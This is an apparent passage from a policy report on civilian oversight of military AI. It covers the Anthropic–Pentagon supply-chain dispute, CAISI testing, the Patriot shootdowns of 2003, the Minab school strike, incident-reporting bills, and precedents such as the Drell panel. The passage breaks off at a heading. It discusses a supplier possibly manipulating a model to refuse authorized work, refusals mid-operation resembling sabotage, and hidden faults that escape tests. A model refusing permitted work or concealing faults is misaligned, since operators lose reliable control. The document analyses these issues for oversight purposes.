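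The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The vote was 2–1, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

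Both judges could be right about the technology, because Anthropic can't alter a model that the military already has but does train the next one. The main question is whether the Pentagon's tests would reveal a deliberate change. Lin noted that the government had not explained why its tests would be insufficient. They might well be insufficient, because a model could behave normally on 3,000 test prompts and still misbehave on one real prompt in 10,000. But the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google or xAI, and "any lawful use" language in a contract would not make a hidden fault easier to find.

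On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision appears to have become public by early December, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude.

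In September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved from Claude to other companies' models and that Maven had switched months earlier, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael reasonably considered it a mistake to have relied on a single model. He also said that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Neither comparison measures how often the new models mistranslate a message.

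### Can a supplier check a customer it cannot see?

A supplier's limits on use are a weak safety check if the supplier can't see how its product is used. Anthropic's two prohibitions were purely contractual, and it had no technical means to enforce them. If a unit had connected Claude to a self-targeting drone, Anthropic would not have known unless someone told it.

An Anthropic executive heard about a use of Claude in an operation and asked a software vendor about it. A supplier in that position could do little more to inspect how its model was used. The Pentagon then listed the question among its reasons for calling Anthropic a risk, which may discourage other suppliers from asking similar questions.

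The supplier could instead train the model to refuse to select targets. That limit would stay with the model even on secret networks. But a request often doesn't show how the answer will be used. A request to rank 40 vehicles by military value could come from an analyst writing a report or from software about to launch a munition. A model that refused both couldn't help the analyst. The Pentagon has also said it fears a refusal in the middle of an operation, so a more effective limit would look more like sabotage to it.

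Anthropic's limits also did not forbid decision support, a more common danger that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover either, so the analyst with the mistranslated message would not have violated the contract.

A supplier has more influence before the sale. It knows from its own tests where the model fails, and it can warn the customer or refuse to sell. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, which is good evidence that it meant its warning about autonomous weapons. Usually, though, a company has a financial reason to describe its model as ready. Competition also weakens a refusal. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and within months the Pentagon was using their models. The warning about reliability may apply to those models too, but the Pentagon could treat it as one company's opinion.

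### The Commerce Department's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and does not sell AI models. It announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* describes three more from May 2026. The agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release.

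ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can measure a model's full capabilities. In this respect, CAISI's results may be more informative for the military than tests of the public product would be. But the evaluations focus on national security capabilities and risks, such as helping a hacker, and a model that is useless to hackers could still misread an intercepted message.

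The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI will use these environments. Evaluators from several agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. They can ask a commercial model secret questions, for example about weapon designs, to learn whether the public version is dangerous. A review of classified military AI, such as the system in Maven, would instead require access to the military's version, with its instructions, tools and intelligence data. CAISI does not appear to have published any test of that kind.

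CAISI does not depend on the companies' profits, though it relies on their cooperation. It is much less independent of the administration. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, answers to the same president as Hegseth. According to OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan.

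The Commerce Department and the Pentagon don't always agree. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on Anthropic despite comments by Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A tester in one department might therefore be willing to criticize a system in another. But if CAISI found that a model in Maven was unreliable, the Pentagon could keep using it, and the president could settle the dispute in private.

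### The June 2026 framework

In June 2026 Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Two government actions that month made the framework look less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

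A civilian department can thus stop a company from offering a model, whereas neither DOT&E nor JASON can block a weapon. But the Commerce Department has no comparable power to stop the Pentagon from using a model it already has.

The framework is hard to assess further because the administration was refusing to release information about it as of early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Some of that information could help an attacker, such as the exact questions evaluators use to test whether a model can design a weapon. The names of the participating agencies, the number of models they have tested and the general subjects of the tests seem much safer to publish.

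For military safety, it would be most useful to know whether the framework covers versions made for the armed forces. The 30-day period comes before a model's release, and a company may build the military version later, with fewer safeguards and new tools. If the government tests only the original version, the military version could reach a secret network without any civilian examining it.

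## Accident investigations and evidence gathered from outside

If no civilian tests a military model before troops use it, the first public evidence about its safety may come from an accident. Investigators can find out things that are hard to learn on a test range, such as whether a tired operator checked the software's label. But the military usually investigates its own accidents and decides how much to publish.

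### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

One of the best-documented American cases involves the Patriot, an Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify the objects its radar detects and show them to operators as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded signals with them, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF).

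During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. On March 22 or 23, 2003 (accounts differ), a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. Two days later, a battery locked on to an American F-16, which fired on the battery because its pilot believed it was an enemy missile site, according to SpaceNews. On April 2, a battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile. The battery notified air defense headquarters, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track, according to a military summary described in a news report on the AI Incident Database. The pilot killed was Lieutenant Nathan White, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

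Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed the Tornado's faulty IFF transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defense and followed existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* adds that the British eventually blamed the transponder too, but that one unofficial account claimed the Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for a missile. Both explanations could be right, because a faulty transponder would explain why the Patriot system didn't identify the Tornado as friendly, but not why it classified the aircraft as a missile.

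The Defense Science Board (2005) supported the unofficial account on this point. In its public summary, it reported that the system had classified one of the aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It identified three main problems:

- The IFF system performed very poorly. It had also done so in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.
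- Batteries had weak links to other radars and headquarters, so a crew often could not compare its picture of the sky with anyone else's.
- The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software.

Automatic operation makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when a crew may have only seconds to respond. But in 30 days of war, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing according to which officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

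Even a very rare error can kill people when a system makes millions of observations. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries had observed every flight, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. An error rate of one in a million would then produce two or three mistakes. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to show that the rate was that low, according to the formula in the section on operational testing.

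The same record looks much worse as a share of engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets. A program office could truthfully call the error extremely rare even though almost one in five engagements was against a friendly aircraft.

### What the Patriot inquiry left secret

The board's task force worked for about ten months, but its public summary contains only three pages of findings, and the full report is classified. The summary does not explain what made the software label a Tornado as a missile, how long the operators had to object, or how often Patriots had misclassified aircraft without firing. An enemy who knew what caused the error could use it to trick a battery into wasting missiles. The time operators had and the frequency of misclassifications seem safer to publish, at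 least as rounded figures.

Limited data was an obstacle in addition to secrecy. The board wrote that there was often too little to establish the exact causes, so even the classified report may leave some of these questions open.

The task force was also only partly independent of the program. Its government adviser came from the Army office responsible for Patriot and gave five of the seven briefings at the first meeting. The task force later heard from the Army's inspector general, Air Force investigators and the Center for Naval Analyses, among others. It judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success" but still told the Army to give operators more control.

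Programmers wrote Patriot's classification rules without machine learning, so an engineer with the code and the radar data could in principle find the rule the system had applied and change it. The tank-finding model has no such rule. If it mistakes a bus for a tank, developers can retrain it on more pictures of buses, but they then have to check whether the new version makes different mistakes.

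The lessons about people and conditions still apply. An operator who has seen the tank-finding model label 200 vehicles correctly may stop looking closely at the next one. A model that works well on a test range with many tanks may produce mostly false alarms in a region where tanks are rare and buses are common.

Investigators would also need better records than they had in 2003. For the loitering munition, they would need the exact version of the model, the video it received, the boxes it drew and the time the operator took to respond. The munition explodes when it hits its target, so the Army would have to transmit these records before impact.

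### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a sharply partisan summary of reporting by Bloomberg and others. Other counts range from 150 to 175.

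The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Central Command had taken the coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The database still listed the school as part of the military compound next door, although a wall had separated the two for about ten years. According to Just Security, officers reportedly did not check the entry against current imagery or intelligence. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the military's systems were not connected and the note went unseen.

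There is good evidence that the military used AI to choose targets in the war on Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The evidence that AI contributed to the deaths in Minab is weaker, and the accounts have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected human error. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported much the same from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. In September, however, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed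 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who listed overreliance on AI as a contributing factor along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts. The headline goes further than the finding because it mentions only AI.

The September account probably deserves more weight, because its sources took part in the review and had months more evidence. But they were anonymous, and outsiders can't check what they meant by "overreliance". It could mean that Maven proposed the school as a target, or that a person picked the school from an old list and nobody checked it because the staff had come to expect software to catch such errors.

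To decide between these possibilities, investigators would need at least three records: who or what first proposed the building as a target, what Maven showed about it, and how long anyone spent checking it. The third may matter most. If 20 analysts had worked for 24 hours on 1,000 targets, they could have spent about 29 minutes on each. Even with these records, investigators would have to ask whether the same outdated entry would have led to the same strike without AI, since a planner with a paper list could have made the same mistake. The Washington Post reported, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the building was on a US target list and that one person familiar with the strike said it had been identified as a factory.

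A Lawfare article argues that the problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, not the use of AI in it. This seems right about the database, but AI can make a bad process more dangerous by sending many more targets through it each day.

News organizations have reported that the Pentagon used AI in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but this does not show that the AI harmed anyone or made a mistake.

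Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This check would help if a model mistook a bus for a tank. It might not have helped in Minab, because the outdated Defense Intelligence Agency database could have counted as the non-AI source. The bill also exempts missile defense, so it would not cover a system like Patriot.

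### Who controls the Minab report

The military opened a formal investigation in March, an official who was not authorized to speak publicly told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, which should have made it more independent. But legislators say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report on KEYT's website. The command under investigation could therefore delay findings about its own conduct.

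In July, legislators publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the nearly finished report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest. The report does not appear to have become public by early December.

The Pentagon has good reasons to withhold parts of the report, such as protecting how it collects intelligence on Iranian bases. These reasons would have been just as strong on November 4 as on November 2, so they can't explain a delay tied to the election.

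### What people without clearances can establish

Outsiders quickly established the basic facts about the Minab school strike. President Trump first blamed Iran, but footage showed a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Just Security describes how an investigative collective matched video of the missile to the location. A July reconstruction by the Associated Press, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), combined video and other open sources with human rights reports and interviews with researchers and civilians inside and outside Iran. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school had been "clearly identifiable" and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

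Outsiders can often use satellite pictures, video and site visits to show what a weapon hit, what the building was and who died, but they can't see what was on an analyst's screen. They learn mainly about strikes that leave witnesses or visible damage, and almost never about a strike that was called off because an operator recognized a bus in time. Visiting the site is difficult during a war, and the governments on both sides have reasons to mislead visitors.

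The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. The New York Times used requests and lawsuits to obtain the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, mostly from air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and published them in 2021. But agencies may withhold properly classified records, trade secrets and internal deliberations, and may sometimes refuse to confirm that a record exists. A professor who requested the tank-finding model's test results would probably wait a long time and receive blacked-out pages.

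Budget documents and contract notices can show that a program exists, which company works on it and how much it costs. A contract notice might show that the Army wants a model to detect tanks in snow, but it would not show whether the model can do so. Programs whose existence is secret may be missing from public budgets or listed under vague names.

Lawsuits can force the government to explain itself to a judge. For example, Anthropic's case against the Pentagon revealed that the company can't read prompts or change its model on classified networks. This information came out because a company with a contract and a lot of money had a reason to sue. Relatives of people killed in a foreign strike are much less likely to get into an American court, and the government can ask judges to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

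### Leaks, lawful disclosures and press access

Insiders can supply information that satellite pictures and contract notices don't show. Federal law protects service members from reprisal for lawful complaints to an inspector general or a member of Congress, but a sergeant who gave a reporter classified pictures of the tank-finding model's mistakes could face prosecution. A lawful complaint can get a problem fixed, but the public may never learn about the problem.

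Leaks reach the public faster, but the people who leak choose what to reveal. In the Minab case, people who had worked on Maven and people responsible for the database might each want to blame the other's system. Reporters can compare several sources, but without the documents they can't rule out that the sources are all repeating the same mistaken briefing.

In October 2025 the Pentagon made it riskier for reporters to seek such information. It required journalists with building passes to sign a statement acknowledging new rules. The rules allowed the department to treat reporters as a security risk and take away their passes if they solicited unauthorized disclosures from its staff, including disclosures of some unclassified information. Nearly all major news organizations, including Fox News, refused to sign, and their reporters turned in their passes. The Pentagon called the rules common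 sense and said reporters had only to acknowledge them, not agree with them. The New York Times sued in December 2025, arguing that the rules violated the Constitution.

The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in keeping visitors away from secrets, but asking officials questions is a reporter's ordinary work, and officials already have a legal duty to protect classified information. The rules did not stop all leaks. In 2026, The New York Times, NPR and Bloomberg all learned about the Minab inquiry from unnamed officials. It is harder to know which stories reporters missed because they no longer met staff in the building's corridors. A junior engineer worried about a test result may be more likely to talk to a familiar reporter than to a stranger.

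### The proposed incident repository

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would create a "centralized incident reporting repository" (Breaking Defense, 2026) to track system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft includes substantial parts of an earlier bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's Senate version, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), describes a repository in detail, though the committee may have changed some of the details.

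Under Kelly's bill, the military would have to report:

- malfunctions that affect the use of force
- unintended or anomalous behavior
- cases in which a system selected or attacked a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody carried out the attack
- failures in the interaction between people and machines that affect control of the system
- other safety events that the secretary of defense chooses to include

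The repository would cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, so it should include Maven. If the tank-finding model mistook a bus for a tank and the operator refused to fire, the unit would have to report the near miss. These reports are valuable because near misses are usually much more common than accidents. If the model mislabeled 500 vehicles and operators caught 400 of the mistakes, investigators who studied only the attacks that followed would miss those 400.

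The bill directs the Pentagon to model its reporting practices on aviation safety systems as far as practicable. The best-known American example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976.

| | Kelly's proposed repository | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The secretary of defense | NASA, which does not regulate pilots |
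| Is reporting required? | Yes | No, it is voluntary |
| Protection for people who report | A separate provision lets operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal | NASA removes names, and pilots can often avoid penalties for unintentional violations |
| Who can read the results | Pentagon staff receive relevant findings, and the defense committees get a classified briefing at least twice a year | Anyone can search a public database of reports |

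The aviation regulator gave NASA the job of collecting pilots' safety reports partly because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. A drone operator might be just as reluctant to report to a database run by the Pentagon. Mandatory reporting helps only if someone notices when a report is missing, and the operator may be the only person who knows about a near miss.

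The public would get much less from Kelly's repository than from NASA's. The bill doesn't require any unclassified report, and it applies the usual classification rules to the repository's contents. Full reports could show an enemy exactly when a weapon fails, so publishing them all would be a mistake. But the Pentagon could publish yearly totals for each type of incident and say how many led to a change in a system. It should also record how often units use each system. Ten reports from 100 uses would be alarming, while ten from 100,000 might mean that the system works well or that hardly anyone reports incidents.

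Warnings also need to reach operators quickly. A Patriot shot down the Tornado about ten days before another Patriot destroyed Lieutenant White's jet. A briefing twice a year would have come too late for him, but an immediate warning to every battery might have helped.

A case like Minab would pose a different problem for the repository, because the people who file reports would first have to decide whether AI was involved. If Central Command had agreed with the officials who said in March that new technology was an unlikely cause, it might not have filed a report. The Pentagon could avoid this by requiring a report whenever a strike goes wrong and AI helped choose or check the target at any stage, and by letting investigators determine the cause.

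A House Armed Services subcommittee drafted its own reporting program, which, according to Mondaq, would let both contractors and Pentagon personnel report exploitable weaknesses as well as incidents. An engineer at the company that trained the tank-finding model could then report, before anyone fires at the wrong vehicle, that a certain kind of netting causes the model to misidentify vehicles.

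## How outsiders have reviewed other secret programs

In December 1990, three physicists with access to nuclear weapons secrets published a report naming the American warheads that worried them most. Warhead designs are at least as sensitive as anything in the tank-finding model, so the report is probably the best precedent for a public safety review of a secret weapon. Newer methods can check a secret object while revealing almost nothing about it, but engineers have tried them mostly on small or harmless examples.

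### The Drell panel

In May 1990, scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories unanimously urged a Senate subcommittee to remove the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile, from bombers on alert. The Washington Post (1990) reported that the testimony was impromptu and seemed to surprise the Energy and Defense Departments.

The House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, then asked for an independent review. It chose Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, to chair a panel with Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, and John Foster, who had run the Livermore weapons laboratory and later the Pentagon's research. The committee let the panel decide what it needed to see, and the energy secretary promised his department's full cooperation. The panel visited a Trident submarine base and a bomber base but had no chance to see the Army's weapons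 in the field.

Foster's career shows how hard it is to find a reviewer who understands warheads but has never worked for the people who make them. The panel was independent mostly because Congress, not either department, had asked for the report.

*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by a House Armed Services Committee panel, singled out two weapons. One was the W69, the warhead on the SRAM-A missile. If a bomber carrying it caught fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashed into the bomber beside the runway, the warhead could scatter plutonium or perhaps even produce a nuclear explosion.

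The other was the W88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. The missile carries up to eight of them in a ring around its third-stage motor. Both the motor's propellant and the conventional explosive that starts each warhead's nuclear reaction can detonate. The panel worried that an accident while loading a missile into a submarine might detonate the motor and throw fragments into the warheads. When the designers chose the warhead's explosive in 1983, a less sensitive one was available, but it is heavier for the same energy. Using it would have meant giving up one warhead in eight, perhaps 10 percent of the missile's range, or a modest amount of explosive yield. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent.

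Readers without clearances could therefore see what the danger was, what reducing it would have cost, and who had decided against it. They also learned that only about half of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system and only a quarter had the less sensitive explosive. The panel put its detailed assessment of individual weapons and excerpts from earlier secret reviews in a classified section.

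### What changed after the report

The Pentagon took the SRAM-A off alert in June 1990, six months before the panel's report came out, so the report didn't cause that decision. But insiders had raised concerns about the weapon since 1974, and according to the panel, the decision came after the public learned of them. A 1985 presidential task group had found it "distressing" that engineers identified ways to improve safety in 1973 and nobody began modifying weapons until 1984. The timing is fairly good evidence that publicity helped, although the end of the Cold War made it much easier to take bombers off alert.

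By 1995, even the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group that often criticizes the weapons laboratories, judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the panel's concerns had mostly been dealt with, partly because the military had retired older weapons. The main exception is the W88, which is still in service with the more sensitive explosive. The two departments also set up a joint advisory committee on the safety and security of nuclear weapons, as the panel had recommended.

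### Could a similar panel review military AI?

The Drell panel had something that a panel on military AI would lack, which was a published numerical standard. Since 1968, the chance that a warhead detonates prematurely in an accident must not exceed one in a million. Nobody can test that directly. Engineers instead put two "strong links" in the arming circuit, each of which blocks stray electricity. They had evidence that each link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand, so if the links fail independently:

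1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

If a second AI model checked the tank-finding model's answers but had learned from the same pictures, both would probably fail on the same snowy ones. If each is wrong about one vehicle in 100, the chance that both are wrong about the same vehicle could be as high as one in 100, in which case the second model adds nothing. A device that stops the munition from arming outside a set area is a better second link because it doesn't use the camera.

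The panel also wrote that in any dispute, a system should have to be proven safe, and that a lack of evidence that it is unsafe isn't enough. The Air Force's 2021 test is a good reason to apply the same rule to AI.

Other conditions are less favorable for reviewing AI. The panel finished within about seven months of the Senate testimony, and the warheads it studied hardly changed in that time, whereas a model updated monthly would have gone through half a dozen versions. The warheads came from government laboratories that kept the design data, but reviewers of a commercial model might ask for training records that the Pentagon never bought. Three people could review the important warhead types in one study, but they could not review 378 AI projects.

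A similar panel could still review Maven or a single weapon that the Army plans to buy in large numbers, such as the loitering munition. Congress could commission one without passing a law, but it would need the Pentagon's cooperation to get the members onto access lists.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Drell panel wrote one report, whereas Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to provide ongoing oversight of the Energy Department sites that build and maintain nuclear weapons. According to the DNFSB, its five members are civilian nuclear safety experts appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

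The board has a legal right to the department's sites, staff and records. After the department restricted that access in 2018, Congress rewrote the law so that the energy secretary can refuse information only to people who lack the right clearance or don't need it for their work. The board can't order the department to do anything, but it can force a public answer:

1. The board sends the energy secretary a draft recommendation, and the secretary has 30 days to comment.
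2. The board publishes the final version, leaving out anything classified.
3. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, also in public.
4. If the secretary rejects it and the board repeats it, the secretary must make a final decision and explain it to Congress.

DOT&E can also demand data, but nobody has to respond publicly to its findings. For the tank-finding model, a duty to respond might be more useful than another report. Under such a duty, if a board recommended new tests in snow after every retraining, the defense secretary would have to agree or refuse under their own name.

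The board has no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves, or over naval reactors and the transport of nuclear materials. It can object to how workers lift a warhead, and may see secret design information when that requires it, but it can't object to the explosive inside. A board for military AI with the same exclusion could inspect the computers that train the tank-finding model but would have no authority over the munition.

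The board's recent history shows the risk of relying on appointed members. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) found that only two of the five seats were filled in August 2025, below the quorum of three. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left in October. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that his departure left Patricia Lee as the only member. The Spokesman-Review explained that after a year without a quorum, a point the board would reach in January 2026, it could no longer issue the formal recommendations that the energy secretary has to answer. Staff could still inspect sites and send advice. Before leaving, Summers gave senior officials the power to require reports from the Energy Department, according to the Exchange Monitor.

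So a president who dislikes the board's findings can leave its seats empty, which has much the same effect as abolishing it or firing its members. There is no good evidence that this was the motive here. But a law setting up a similar body for AI should probably let members stay until their successors arrive. Congress mostly stopped DNFSB members from doing so in the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act.

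The board's methods also suit buildings better than software. A plutonium facility stays in place for decades, and the board can station inspectors at major sites. The comment period and the secretary's deadline add up to 75 days, and a model with monthly updates would have been updated twice in that time. A board for AI should therefore aim its recommendations at procedures, such as when to retest, and leave individual versions to the testers.

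### Britain's ethics panel and its policy on dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence has had a standing panel of outsiders on military AI, the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, since 2021. It advises on policy and doesn't inspect systems. The ministry describes it as a source of "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" with no power to make decisions. A senior official chairs the panel.

The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) list who attended the December 2025 meeting. The outside members included an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems, the head of an analytics firm, academics from Portsmouth and Oxford, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. An exchange officer at the Pentagon's AI office also attended, in a personal capacity. The ministry deserves credit for inviting a campaigner, but membership is by invitation only,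 so it could stop inviting one.

The terms of reference, from the Ministry of Defence (2020), give panel members no right to demand anything. Officials in the ministry's own AI policy unit choose the briefings and evidence and circulate the papers at least 48 hours before a meeting. Members are expected to give about two hours a quarter to meetings, and may not disclose details of the discussions beyond what the ministry has published. Drell and his colleagues could decide what was necessary for their review, whereas the ministry could refuse to tell a British panelist how a target-recognition model performs in snow.

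At first the ministry kept the panel's minutes private. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, obtained panel papers through a freedom of information request, and its *Military AI* (2023) reports that independent members had repeatedly pressed for more openness. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the ministry to publish the minutes and widen the panel's remit to cover how ethical principles work in armed conflict, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). By the panel's tenth meeting, in February 2025, the ministry was routinely publishing minutes, but without attributing points to individual members.

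The panel's advice isn't binding, but it has had some influence. According to the Ministry of Defence's own account, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the members played a key part in developing the ministry's five ethical principles for AI and have reviewed draft policy and real case studies. In December 2025 they discussed decision-support systems, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 leaves out. They warned that software used long before anyone picks a target can have an "invisible" influence on that choice, and they wanted to find ways for operators to disagree with the software's output.

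Britain's detailed rules are in a 2024 policy on dependable AI called JSP 936. Each of 17 defense organizations, from the Army to the agency that builds submarines, has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who must submit a yearly statement backed by evidence that auditors can check. These officers work for the organizations whose AI they report on, and they don't test or certify systems. The Ministry of Defence published a summary of their first statements, which it called a baseline, but the summary covers governance, staff and training and gives no results for any particular model. The policy doesn't list acceptable systems either. *JSP 936 Part 1* explains that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. This is sensible, since one tank-finding model can be well tested and another not, but it leaves outsiders with no way to tell which is which.

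The panel may no longer exist. At the December meeting, the ministry had not yet confirmed the panel's future chair, and members, who had last met in February, asked to meet more often. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) reports that the ministry has since replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", but the ministry's page still described the old panel in the present tense in August 2026. If the panel has been replaced, the most important questions are whether the new group publishes its minutes and still includes critics.

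Any such group has trouble keeping up with fast purchasing. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) describes a route, opened in April 2026, for buying AI and other software in three months, down from a previous average of 6.5 years. If the panel again went more than nine months between meetings, as it did in 2025, the ministry could buy three systems in a row in that time.

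### Checking a warhead without seeing it

All of these arrangements need reviewers whom the government trusts with secrets. The problem is harder in arms control, because the inspector may work for an enemy. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, the inspector has to confirm that an object in a sealed container is a real warhead without learning how it is built.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads using zero-knowledge proofs, a method from cryptography for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Their method needs one warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine, for instance one the inspector picked at random from a deployed missile. The inspector then checks whether other objects match it.

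A beam of neutrons passes through each object onto a grid of detectors. The pattern of counts would be a rough X-ray of the warhead, which is secret. So the owner secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the opposite pattern, chosen so that the two add up to the same number everywhere. With made-up numbers and a target of 1,000:

| Detector | Secretly preloaded | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
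|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,050 |
| C | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,300 |

The inspector reads only the totals. A genuine warhead gives about 1,000 in every detector, which the inspector knew in advance and therefore learns nothing from. The fake gives 1,300 in detector C. (The extra 50 in detector B could be chance, since counts near 1,000 normally vary by about 32.)

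The owner could try to cheat by preloading a different pattern to suit the fake. The owner therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes with the accepted warhead and which with the new object. An owner who tailored one set to each object has a 50 percent chance of getting caught in each round. After ten rounds, the chance of going undetected is (1/2)^10, or about one in 1,000.

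In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, tested the method on arrangements of small metal cubes in place of warheads. The detectors revealed when someone had changed the arrangement. This demonstrated the physics, but the test involved no secret objects and didn't require any government's agreement.

The method can show that two warheads match but not that either is safe, because if all W88s shared a dangerous design, they would all pass.

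### Proving a model's test score

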